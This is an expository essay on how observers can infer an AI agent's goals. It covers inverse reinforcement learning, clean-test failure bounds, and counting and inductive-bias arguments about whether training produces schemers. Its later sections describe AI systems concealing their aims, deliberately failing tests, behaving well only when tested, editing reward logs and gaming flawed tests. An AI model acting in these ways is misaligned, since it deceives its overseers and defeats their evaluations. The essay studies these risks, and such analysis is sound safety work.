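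An infra-Bayesian can learn if a hypothesis puts lasting limits on what may happen. Kosoy and Pathak study a game in which an adversary secretly picks one such hypothesis, then in each round chooses any distribution that hypothesis allows. For a special case, they found an efficient algorithm whose average shortfall from the best payoff it could have guaranteed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can handle them.

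### When nothing is ruled out

A worst-case rule needs some limit on what can happen. Suppose a hostile agent could get around any restriction and, if the observer refused to use it, could do just as much damage through someone else. All three options would then have a worst result of −100, so maximin would give no reason to prefer any of them. If refusing also saved the observer a small fee, maximin would favour refusing for that reason alone, even if the agent were almost certainly benign and very useful.

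Infra-Bayesianism avoids part of this problem by averaging over hypotheses. If the worst result under the second hypothesis is −100 for every option, that hypothesis lowers all three averages by 10, so their order doesn't change. The observer then trusts the agent, because trusting is best under the first hypothesis and, by assumption, caution would not help under the second. This result depends on the observer having 90% confidence in a hypothesis that rules something out. An observer with only the second hypothesis would still have no reason to prefer one option over another.

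### Changing one's mind

Sets of priors can also lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose a woman has bet on black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball, tells her whether it is yellow, and offers to switch her bet to red or yellow for a dollar. If the ball is yellow, she has already won and keeps her bet. If it isn't, she updates every prior in her set. Black could now have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and red any from 1/3 to 1. She judges each bet by its lowest probability, so she prefers red and pays the dollar. Overall, this amounts to betting on red or yellow, which she thought was the worse bet before the draw, and paying a dollar whenever the ball isn't yellow.

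Infra-Bayesianism prevents this with a different update rule, under which she also keeps track of her expected winnings under each prior in the cases the evidence has ruled out. If she includes what she would have won with a yellow ball, keeping her bet gives a 2/3 chance of winning under every prior, while swapping could give as little as 1/3, so she keeps it. This makes her consistent, but her choice now depends on winnings in a situation she knows has not occurred.

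Information can also make a belief less definite, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an agent looks at a fair coin and reports the result, and you have no idea how likely it is to tell the truth. Before the report, your probability for heads is 1/2. If the agent reports heads, your probability becomes the chance that it is truthful, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if it reports tails. Before the report, you would pay $4 for a ticket worth $10 if the coin shows heads. Afterwards, if you assume the worst, you would pay nothing for it, whatever the agent reported, so you might prefer not to hear the report.

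The philosopher Bradley defends sets of priors against this and other objections. One could reply that the wider range is accurate, because what you can learn from the report depends on the agent's honesty, about which you know nothing. A Bayesian stays at 1/2 for heads only by assuming that the agent is exactly as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

### Do bets reveal a probability?

Bayesians often reply that an observer has to act, and so cannot avoid having a probability. An observer who restricts the agent in our example behaves as if the probability of hostility were between 4.8% and 23%. We could narrow that range to a single number by offering the observer many such choices or bets.

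Defenders of sets of priors, also known as imprecise probabilities, deny that the range would always narrow to one number. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the agent is hostile. A person with a single probability of 5% would buy it for anything less than $5 and sell it for anything more. Someone whose priors run from 1% to 10% would buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $10. At prices in between, they would do neither. We could force them to buy or sell at $5, but this would show only what they do under pressure. In Ellsberg's case, people's choices fit no single distribution, even when nobody forces them.

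Formal arguments for a single probability have similar gaps. Representation theorems prove that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility with some probability distribution. These conditions usually include being able to rank any two options, which someone with imprecise beliefs may be unable to do. Dutch book arguments show that people whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens, but they usually assume that a person will take one side of every bet. Bradley criticises both kinds of argument, as well as arguments based on the accuracy of beliefs.

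A Bayesian can answer that declining bets has a cost too. Suppose someone offers the person with the range of 1% to 10% the ticket above for $5 and then, for $92, a ticket that pays $100 if the agent is benign. The tickets' lowest expected values are $1 and $90, which are below their prices, so the person declines both. Together the tickets cost $97 and always pay $100. Anyone with a single probability would buy at least one, because the two expected values would add up to $100, more than the total price. Someone with a set of priors would buy the tickets as a pair, but may miss the sure gain of $3 if they decline the first without knowing that the second is coming.

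## What observed behaviour can establish

An observer may try to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Ziebart and colleagues did this with taxi drivers, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method for inferring the reward function behind a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

To infer an agent's goals from its actions, an observer has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent this process as a planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward function could have produced it.

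### Three explanations of one robot

Suppose a robot can go to a garden or a roof each day, and always goes to the garden. It may like the garden and choose well, dislike the garden and choose as badly as possible, or care about neither place and follow an instruction to go to the garden.

| Planner | Reward for garden | Reward for roof |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
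| Picks the garden whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The same construction works for any agent. If a planner p produces a policy from a reward function R, we can define an opposite planner, −p, that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Given −R, −p produces the same policy. Watching the agent in more situations does not help distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in all of them.

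Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and giving shorter programs more weight makes this preference precise. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, this does not settle which planner p and reward R describe the agent. Changing p and R to −p and −R takes little more than two minus signs. If these took five extra bits, the original pair would get 32 times as much weight, but in another language the reversed pair might be shorter. Observations can never change the ratio between the two weights, because both pairs predict the same actions.

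The explanation without goals is also among the simplest, because it is never much longer than the shortest one. A short extra program can take any planner and reward function, compute the policy they produce, and output a planner that follows this policy regardless of reward.

A sensible account of a person also has to identify which of their actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that details like these make the sensible account longer than the simplest ones.

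Their main concern is machines that infer what people want in order to help them. Suppose such a machine must send someone to the garden or the roof, and knows only that one is worth 1 to that person and the other −1. The loss from a wrong choice is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum, and no method can guarantee less.

An observer who only wants to predict the robot can ignore the difference between the first two rows of the table until something changes the planner. If a programmer decides that picking the lowest reward is a bug and makes that robot pick the highest instead, it will start going to the roof.

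A robot that keeps going to the garden may be trying to reach the garden and succeeding, or trying to reach the roof and failing. The observer cannot tell which by assuming that the robot is competent, because it is good at reaching the garden and bad at reaching the roof. The observer needs other evidence of competence, such as the robot's record at tasks where somebody else set the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions.

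### If the observer knows the planner

Knowing the planner makes the problem much easier, but some ambiguity remains. Suppose there is also a cellar, and the robot always picks the place it values most. If it always goes to the garden, it must value the garden most, but the observer cannot tell whether it prefers the roof or the cellar, and so cannot predict where the robot will go if someone locks the garden.

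Mistakes would give the observer more information. Suppose the robot follows the exponential choice model, so it chooses worse places less often, and it goes to the garden on 70% of days, the roof on 20% and the cellar on 10%. The observer can now rank all three places and calculate that the gap in reward between garden and roof is about 1.8 times the gap between roof and cellar. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions fit each kind of behaviour. With unlimited data from an agent that makes mistakes in this way, every reward function that still fits the data ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same.

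Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that this ranking still holds if the observer misjudges how random the agent's choices are, but may fail if the environment changes even slightly. Suppose the robot can take a lift that goes to the garden half the time and the roof half the time. The observer infers from its choices that taking the lift is worth 5 more to it than staying put. Arriving by lift in the garden might be worth 10 and on the roof 0, or the other way round, or 1,005 and −995. An engineer then adjusts the lift to go to the garden 51% of the time. With rewards of 1,005 for the garden and −995 for the roof, the lift is now worth 25. With those rewards swapped, it is worth −15, and the robot will stop using it.

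Such extreme rewards may seem far-fetched, and if the observer knows that each reward lies between 0 and 10, the adjusted lift must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1. The difficulty also arises only if the reward can vary with where an action happens to lead, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Watching the robot use both versions of the lift would also help. If the adjusted lift is worth 5.1, the rewards must be 10 for the garden and 0 for the roof.

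An observer can also go wrong by misjudging how much the agent cares about the future. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that agents discount each further day by the same proportion, but people often discount the near future more steeply. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can be insufficient to determine the preferences of agents who discount in other ways.

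### Treating something as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. In the physical stance, we calculate the motion of its parts from the laws of physics. In the design stance, we rely on knowing how its program works. In the intentional stance, we assume that it wants to win and has sensible beliefs about the board, then work out what it ought to do. Dennett thought the intentional stance was a person's best hope against a strong chess computer, because even the programmers could not follow the program in enough detail to predict its moves. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance.

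An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational, and so favours the explanation that the robot likes the garden over the explanation that it dislikes the garden and chooses badly. This assumption of rationality is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

The intentional stance also works for a thermostat, which behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20°C. Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to compare this stance with a mechanical description. An observer starts with a probability that the system is a "device", which follows a table of inputs and outputs, and a probability that it is an "agent", which pursues a goal. They update both with Bayes' rule as they watch the system.

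Suppose someone puts a robot down at ten different places on a grid, and each time it moves in the one direction that lies on the shortest route to its charger. There are four directions, so a table of moves filled in at random would match all ten with probability 1/4^10, or about one in a million. The agent hypothesis is that the robot takes the shortest route to a particular place. If 20 places are equally likely, this hypothesis gives the moves a probability of 1/20. The moves therefore favour the agent hypothesis over the random table by about 52,000 to one. But the result depends on which devices the observer considers. If the charger had a transmitter, a device that moves towards the strongest radio signal would explain the moves just as well.

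MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assigning it a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and takes the first one 80% of the time. A goal that favours the first action, combined with the exponential choice model, improves the prediction by 0.28 bits per choice. If the agent always took the first action, the improvement would be one bit per choice. If the observer considered only goals that both actions served equally well, there would be no improvement. A small improvement may therefore mean that the observer has not considered the right goal.

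Neither measure settles what the agent will do in new situations. A chatbot that wants to help people and one that wants their approval may give the same answers until a user wants to hear something false.

### Recovering what an agent knows about its world

Observers can sometimes learn more about an agent's knowledge than about its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead recovers a model of the environment from the agent's policy and known goals.

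The method is to give the agent goals of the form "do this or that" and see which one it pursues. For example, suppose a lever turns on a light with some unknown probability. We could ask an agent to pull it 100 times and make the light come on either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these at the start, and a perfect agent will choose whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without pulling the lever ourselves.

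The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see everything, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads to some result with probability P, the observer can estimate P with an error of at most

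√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent can handle goals with 10,001 steps, this falls to 0.007. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit when n is 101 is nearly 0.005, so a competent agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for achieving only immediate results may contain no information about these probabilities, because choosing the best next step does not require knowing how likely it is to work.

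The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's conditions rule out. The recovered models were still accurate, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, to agents that make random choices, and to less general agents.

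An observer could use such a method to learn about an environment that the agent understands better than they do. But the result shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses one to plan. The observer must also be able to set the agent's goals and rely on it to pursue them, because an agent that only pretended to try would give misleading answers.

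### What clean tests can show

An observer may not need to know what an agent wants if they can estimate how often it does harm. Suppose the agent fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the observer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (This means that if the rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.)

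If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 1%. After 3,000 such trials the limit falls to about 0.1%, which still allows about a thousand failures in a million cases. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

This calculation requires no theory of the agent's goals, but it holds only if later cases resemble the trials. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents put no upper limit on how often it might lose to a program trained to beat it. A capable agent can also cause the difference itself, because if it can tell a test from real use, as some current AI systems often can, it may behave well only in the test.

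### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a version of this problem that he calls the treacherous turn. An AI system with unfriendly goals may realise that people will release it only if it seems friendly. It will then cooperate while it is weak and change its behaviour once it is too strong to stop. It might also deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities. It might even accept being switched off if it expected its programmers to replace it with a system that had similar goals.

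Bayes' rule shows how much a clean test can tell the observer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is concealing its aims and a 90% chance that it is benign, and that a benign agent always passes. If a concealing agent always passes too, every clean test is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability of concealment stays at 10%. If a concealing agent slips in one test in five, it passes ten tests in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. After ten clean tests, the probability of concealment is

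0.1 × 0.107 / (0.1 × 0.107 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%.

| How often a concealing agent slips | Probability of concealment after 10 clean tests | After 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| 1 test in 100 | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 test in 5 | 1.2% | practically 0 |

An observer seldom knows how often a concealing agent would slip. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that the agent is concealing something, and think that half of concealing agents would never slip and the other half would slip in one test in five. After ten clean tests, the probability of concealment is 5.8%. More clean tests of the same kind can't lower it below 5.3%, because they can't rule out the agents that never slip. The observer would do better to look for a new kind of test that might catch those agents.

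Bostrom mentions that there may be a moment when a system first realises that deception would be useful, before it has learned to hide the thought. Tests of weaker systems may therefore be more revealing, but their results may not apply to a later system if further training changes its goals.

### Danaher and sceptical theism

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's argument with a position in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good. They give examples such as a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it, and reason that since no greater good seems to require this, probably none does. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about what is good to draw that conclusion. Similarly, Bostrom denies that we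 can conclude an AI system is probably friendly from the fact that it seems friendly. In both cases, a being far more intelligent than us may have plans we cannot see.

Critics object that sceptical theism would leave its adherents unable to decide how to act. If they found a child tied to a tree and bleeding, they could not rule out that the child's suffering served a greater good, so they would have no reason to call an ambulance. Danaher looks for a similar problem in Bostrom's argument. If AI systems can hide their abilities, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be dangerously intelligent and waiting for an opportunity to act.

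Danaher thinks we could draw either of two conclusions from this. We might decide that the idea is absurd, like Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and continue to rely on careful testing. Or we might accept it, worry far more than Bostrom does, and stop AI research. He sees some reason to favour stopping, because we see an AI system only in a few artificial tests, whereas if God made everything, then everything we see is evidence about God's intentions.

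Neither conclusion follows from the possibility of concealment alone. In the example above, perfect concealment makes the tests useless, so the probability stays at 10%. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that Watson had both the ability and the motive to deceive people would have no reason to become more suspicious when it behaved well. The comparison with the sunrise is also weak, because an agent, unlike the sun, may have something to gain by misleading us. With the payoffs in the earlier example of trusting, restricting or refusing an agent, an observer would restrict the agent at a probability of 10% and trust it at 1.2%.

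The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that we cannot treat the human eye as evidence of a divine designer without independent evidence about the designer's aims and abilities. Whether a designer would make the eye more likely to exist depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. A designer who disliked eyes, for example, would not have made any. We could assume that the designer wanted exactly the eyes we have, but the same kind of assumption would make any observation count as evidence of design.

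Archaeologists can recognise a tool without knowing what it was for, but they rely on what they already know about how people make tools. Yudkowsky thought he could recognise an alien machine from its gears, but he assumed that the aliens' goals had some order. Sober's point also applies to the treacherous turn. We can't predict a test result from the claim that an AI system has hidden aims unless we also specify those aims and how well the system can hide them. If we assume a perfect deceiver, every result fits. Evidence about how similar systems behave when they have something to hide could give a more realistic estimate of how often they reveal it.

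### Arvan's argument against testing

In a 2025 article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that developers can never know whether a language model has learned the goal they intended until after it misbehaves, and that testing can at best give them the illusion that they have solved the problem. A language model can behave in far more ways than there are possible games of chess. Any set of tests covers only a tiny part of this range, so many different goals will fit the results. For example, a model whose goal is to be honest and one whose goal is to be honest until 2030 will pass all the same tests before 2030.

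If this argument ruled out knowledge of a model's goals, it would also rule out much of our other knowledge. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called something "grue" if we examine it before some future date and it is green, or if we do not examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. We also trust friends after seeing them in only a few of the situations they might face.

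Arvan's supporters can answer that an AI system, unlike an emerald, could have a reason to change its behaviour after the tests. This is a good reason to take some rival goals more seriously, but it does not make them all equally likely. Tests can also rule out many goals, including any that would lead the model to misbehave in a simulation, where developers can discover the problem before it does real harm. If a model will only face cases like those in its tests, the 3/n bound limits its failure rate whatever goals it has learned.

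Arvan is right that tests cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test. If a developer thinks training is a thousand times more likely to produce a model that wants to be honest than one that wants to be honest until 2030, the ratio will still be a thousand to one after the model passes a million tests in 2029. To defend that ratio, the developer needs to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

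## Inference from selection and training

One way to estimate which goals training produces is to count the goals that would have led to the same results. Joe Carlsmith examined this approach in *Scheming AIs* (2023) for scheming, which means performing well in training to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects in each training session. It could score well because it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the session, such as paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, as long as it sees that collecting coins now will protect its goal and give it more power later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

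Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob probably ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise favour one kind of system over another, however many there are of each.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. On this version, many different goals would lead to scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Very few goals would lead a system to perform well in order to get the laboratory's staff a raise, so Carlsmith does not worry about that possibility. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat above human level, trained by the standard methods of the time.

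Counting also leaves out how strongly training selects. Factories build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of training could halve this ratio, 100 steps would make the odds even, and training a large model may take more than a million steps. But a step can halve the ratio only if schemers differ from other systems in some way that affects training.

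### The parallel with overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A neural network overfits if it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them. A network that has learned the pattern has to answer new examples in a particular way, while an overfitted one can answer them in almost any way. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to learn the pattern, so by this argument training should produce overfitted networks.

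They apply this to a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 of the problems. A function that gets those 992 right can still give any of the possible sums as its answer to each of the others, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. The share of these functions that also get most of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate, but the network still learned to solve problems it had not seen.

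Networks can overfit. Researchers deliberately trained some to do badly on new examples, and these reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same task gave 98.5%. Belrose and Pope attribute the error in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, and suggest the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%.

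Carlsmith replied that overfitting was a reasonable worry before the evidence came in. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. A stranger might reasonably guess that Bob spent his afternoon at a cinema. If the stranger then learns that Bob played golf, this reveals little about where he ate. Carlsmith also thinks that critics of indifference need to explain why it often seems right. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and we know nothing else, we would suspect each about equally.

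The evidence about overfitting could still count against scheming if whatever makes networks generalise also steers them away from scheming, but Carlsmith has not seen a convincing account of what would do both. An overfitted network gets new examples wrong, but a schemer gets them right as long as it is pretending, so a good record on new examples does not distinguish a schemer from an honest system.

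Belrose and Pope also question whether AI systems have goals that can be counted. They regard goals as summaries of behaviour. In their example, a hospital's system uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit the second program's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. It would not blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals explain some behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. His argument assumes AI systems that plan this way, and he agrees that scheming is much less likely in systems that don't.

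### What to count

Alex Turner, a co-author of the theorems about Pac-Man and other retargetable agents, thinks both arguments count the wrong thing. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Suppose ten functions fit the training data, but 90% of the settings that fit produce the same one. That function's share is 10% if we count functions and 90% if we count settings. Turner says a sound argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is much harder. He concludes that the existing counting arguments provide almost no evidence, though he adds that he is not arguing that it will be easy to give AI systems the right goals. Evan Hubinger, who had made a counting argument for scheming, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but said his own argument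 had been about settings.

Others defend a count that gives simpler possibilities more weight. Among strings of 20 bits, 2^15 begin with any given 5-bit program, but only 2^10 with any given 10-bit one. Counting strings therefore automatically favours short programs. It also no longer predicts overfitting, because the rule for addition is much shorter than a table of arbitrary answers. In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender argued that such a count still favours unwanted goals, because there are many of them and "pick a goal at random" is itself a short instruction.

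A sceptic in the same discussion asked what the counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every guess at its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The sceptic also cited a game-playing program that trained on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end and learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training games fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those games.

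The dispute came up again in 2026, in an online exchange that began with Bertrand's paradox. The person who started it argued that counting goals can distort the proportions of complicated minds as badly as a Mercator map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A critic replied that this only moves the problem, because friendly minds would make up a tiny share of almost any space not designed to favour them. The critic argued that, among all possible weight settings for an enormous language model, some would produce a superintelligence, but very few of those would be friendly.

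The first writer answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce a blob of brain tissue. But natural selection produces intelligent animals with legs quite easily. So an outcome's tiny share of the possibilities makes it unlikely only if the process picks among them at random. However, evolution favours legs because they help an animal to move, and the example gives no reason to think that training favours friendly goals. The writer claimed only that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that would. By the end, the writer had accepted that counting the possibilities provides some evidence, and the critic had accepted that the main task is to understand how training changes the odds.

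### Which functions networks learn

Researchers have studied part of this question in small networks to measure inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis gave random weights to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Some functions appeared repeatedly among ten billion random networks. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly no two of those networks would have computed the same one. A formula that closely fits the results gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and implies that it is about 10^39 times as likely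 as the least common. That range is an extrapolation, since ten billion samples are too few to reveal the rarest functions.

All of the common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(b − aK(f))

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the type of network but not on the function. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, except that the structure of the network takes the place of the programming language. The bias towards simplicity helps only when the right answer is simple. The same network generalised poorly when trained on functions with no pattern.

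In practice, though, training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on a few examples, rather than picking weights at random. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), estimated how often this method arrives at each function and compared that with how often the function would appear if someone drew random networks and kept only those that fit the training data perfectly. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. The researchers concluded that most of the inductive bias comes from something other than gradient descent, and that gradient descent has smaller, second-order effects.

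If training works roughly like this, it will tend to find solutions that take up a lot of the space of possible weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, changed a trained network's weights in many random directions, each time until its behaviour had changed by a set amount. They used the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region where networks behave alike. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance that random initial weights would fall in this region was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

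Training can still be likely to find a region this small, because it discards nearly all the alternatives. The likelihood depends on how large the region is compared with others that fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose found that an image classifier made to generalise badly occupied a smaller region than a normal one. They warn that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and a simpler version of their method gives results millions of orders of magnitude too small.

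The solutions that occupy the largest regions of the space of possible networks are not always the best. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different shares of a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Networks trained on the whole collection also fitted any 1% of it, so training on that 1% could in principle have found them. It never did, because they occupied far less of the space than worse networks that fitted the same 600 digits. More data shrank almost every region, but it shrank those of the worse networks faster, so training found the better networks only once the data had ruled out enough of the others.

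Researchers also disagreed about how closely gradient descent resembles random sampling. In one study with at most 32 training examples, random networks that fitted the data generalised worse than networks trained by gradient descent. Another study, with much more data, found that among networks that fitted the data, most of the volume in weight space belonged to those that generalised about as well as trained networks or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked at the range in between. They allowed each weight only two values, so their smallest network had 2^75,958 possible settings. They used a method from physics to estimate how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. As the training set grew from 30 images to 300 and then 600, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank.

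This suggests that with enough data, an observer might predict the result of training by finding which behaviours take up most of the weight space. But these experiments used image classifiers, a small language model and networks that compute logical functions, none of which had anything to gain by misleading its developers. The experiments also did not measure what share of the space leads to scheming.

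### Is scheming simple?

Without such a measurement, people have tried to work out whether an inductive bias towards simplicity would favour schemers. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas an honest system may need a more complicated goal. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a millionth of the network on average. Schemers save even less, because they need to understand what their developers want to imitate it.

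A schemer also has to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and to keep checking whether it is time to stop. If a network can perform 10,000 steps in a row and the first task takes ten, a schemer spends 0.1% of its steps on that task, a thousand times the share of its weights (one millionth) that it might save. Carlsmith presents this as a toy calculation, which assumes that a share of the steps matters about as much as an equal share of the weights. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle clue.

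### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts by describing how training changes an AI system's cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. For example, a robot might have a circuit that makes it reach out whenever it sees rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern has more influence if it changes the probabilities of the system's actions by a larger amount or in more situations. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some actions, and training strengthens the patterns that led to them. A motivation is a pattern that promotes whatever actions the system expects to bring about a certain result.

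The next step is to draw a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and by getting a good score from another model that judges its work, a simple version is:

actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence after release → long-term results

To assess a pattern, an observer works out which actions it would lead to, then follows the graph's arrows to see how much those actions would increase the pattern's influence after release. Often the observer only needs to know where the pattern's goal lies on the graph. For example, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs influence after release to produce them. A competent system will earn high reward to gain that influence, and training will strengthen its desire for paperclips.

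Some goals concern by-products of training that don't themselves affect training. Suppose a system wants the reward recorded in its log files to be high. If it edits the files, the reward used in training stays the same, so the pattern of computation behind this goal gains no influence over the system's behavior. If it can't edit them, its best option may be to pass the tests, and then the pattern does gain influence.

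On this graph, three kinds of motivation can earn as much reward as possible:

| Motivation | What it aims for | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | influence, or something just before it, such as reward | continues to seek reward or influence |
| Scheming | something that results from influence | tries to gain long-term power |
| Mixture | several earlier things, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | depends on the motives, and may resemble behaviour in training |

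The motivation the developers intended is often missing from this list. For example, if a test contains a mistake, a system that writes correct code will fail it, while one that writes code to suit the test will pass. Developers can correct the test or change the training instructions to ask for whatever the test rewards. Intended motivations may also survive without earning the most reward. Many current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more.

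Varied training makes a mixture of motives less likely. A system with a separate motive for each familiar task will do worse on a new kind of task than one that works out what would earn reward there. But if developers use only a few ways of calculating reward, one motive for each may be enough.

When two motivations earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. Simplicity may favour having one goal for all situations, and counting the possible goals favours schemers over fitness-seekers. Speed favours fitness-seekers, because they can skip working out why reward is useful. A schemer that only ever needs to seek reward may also lose the reasoning it doesn't use and become a fitness-seeker. The intended motivation could have an advantage if the training data makes it especially familiar.

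### Selection with numbers

The model resembles Bayesian updating, with the implicit priors as the starting odds. Suppose an observer thinks that intended goals start at odds of 1 to 99 against all others, and that each of three rounds of training improves those odds tenfold:

| Rounds completed | Odds of an intended goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
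| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

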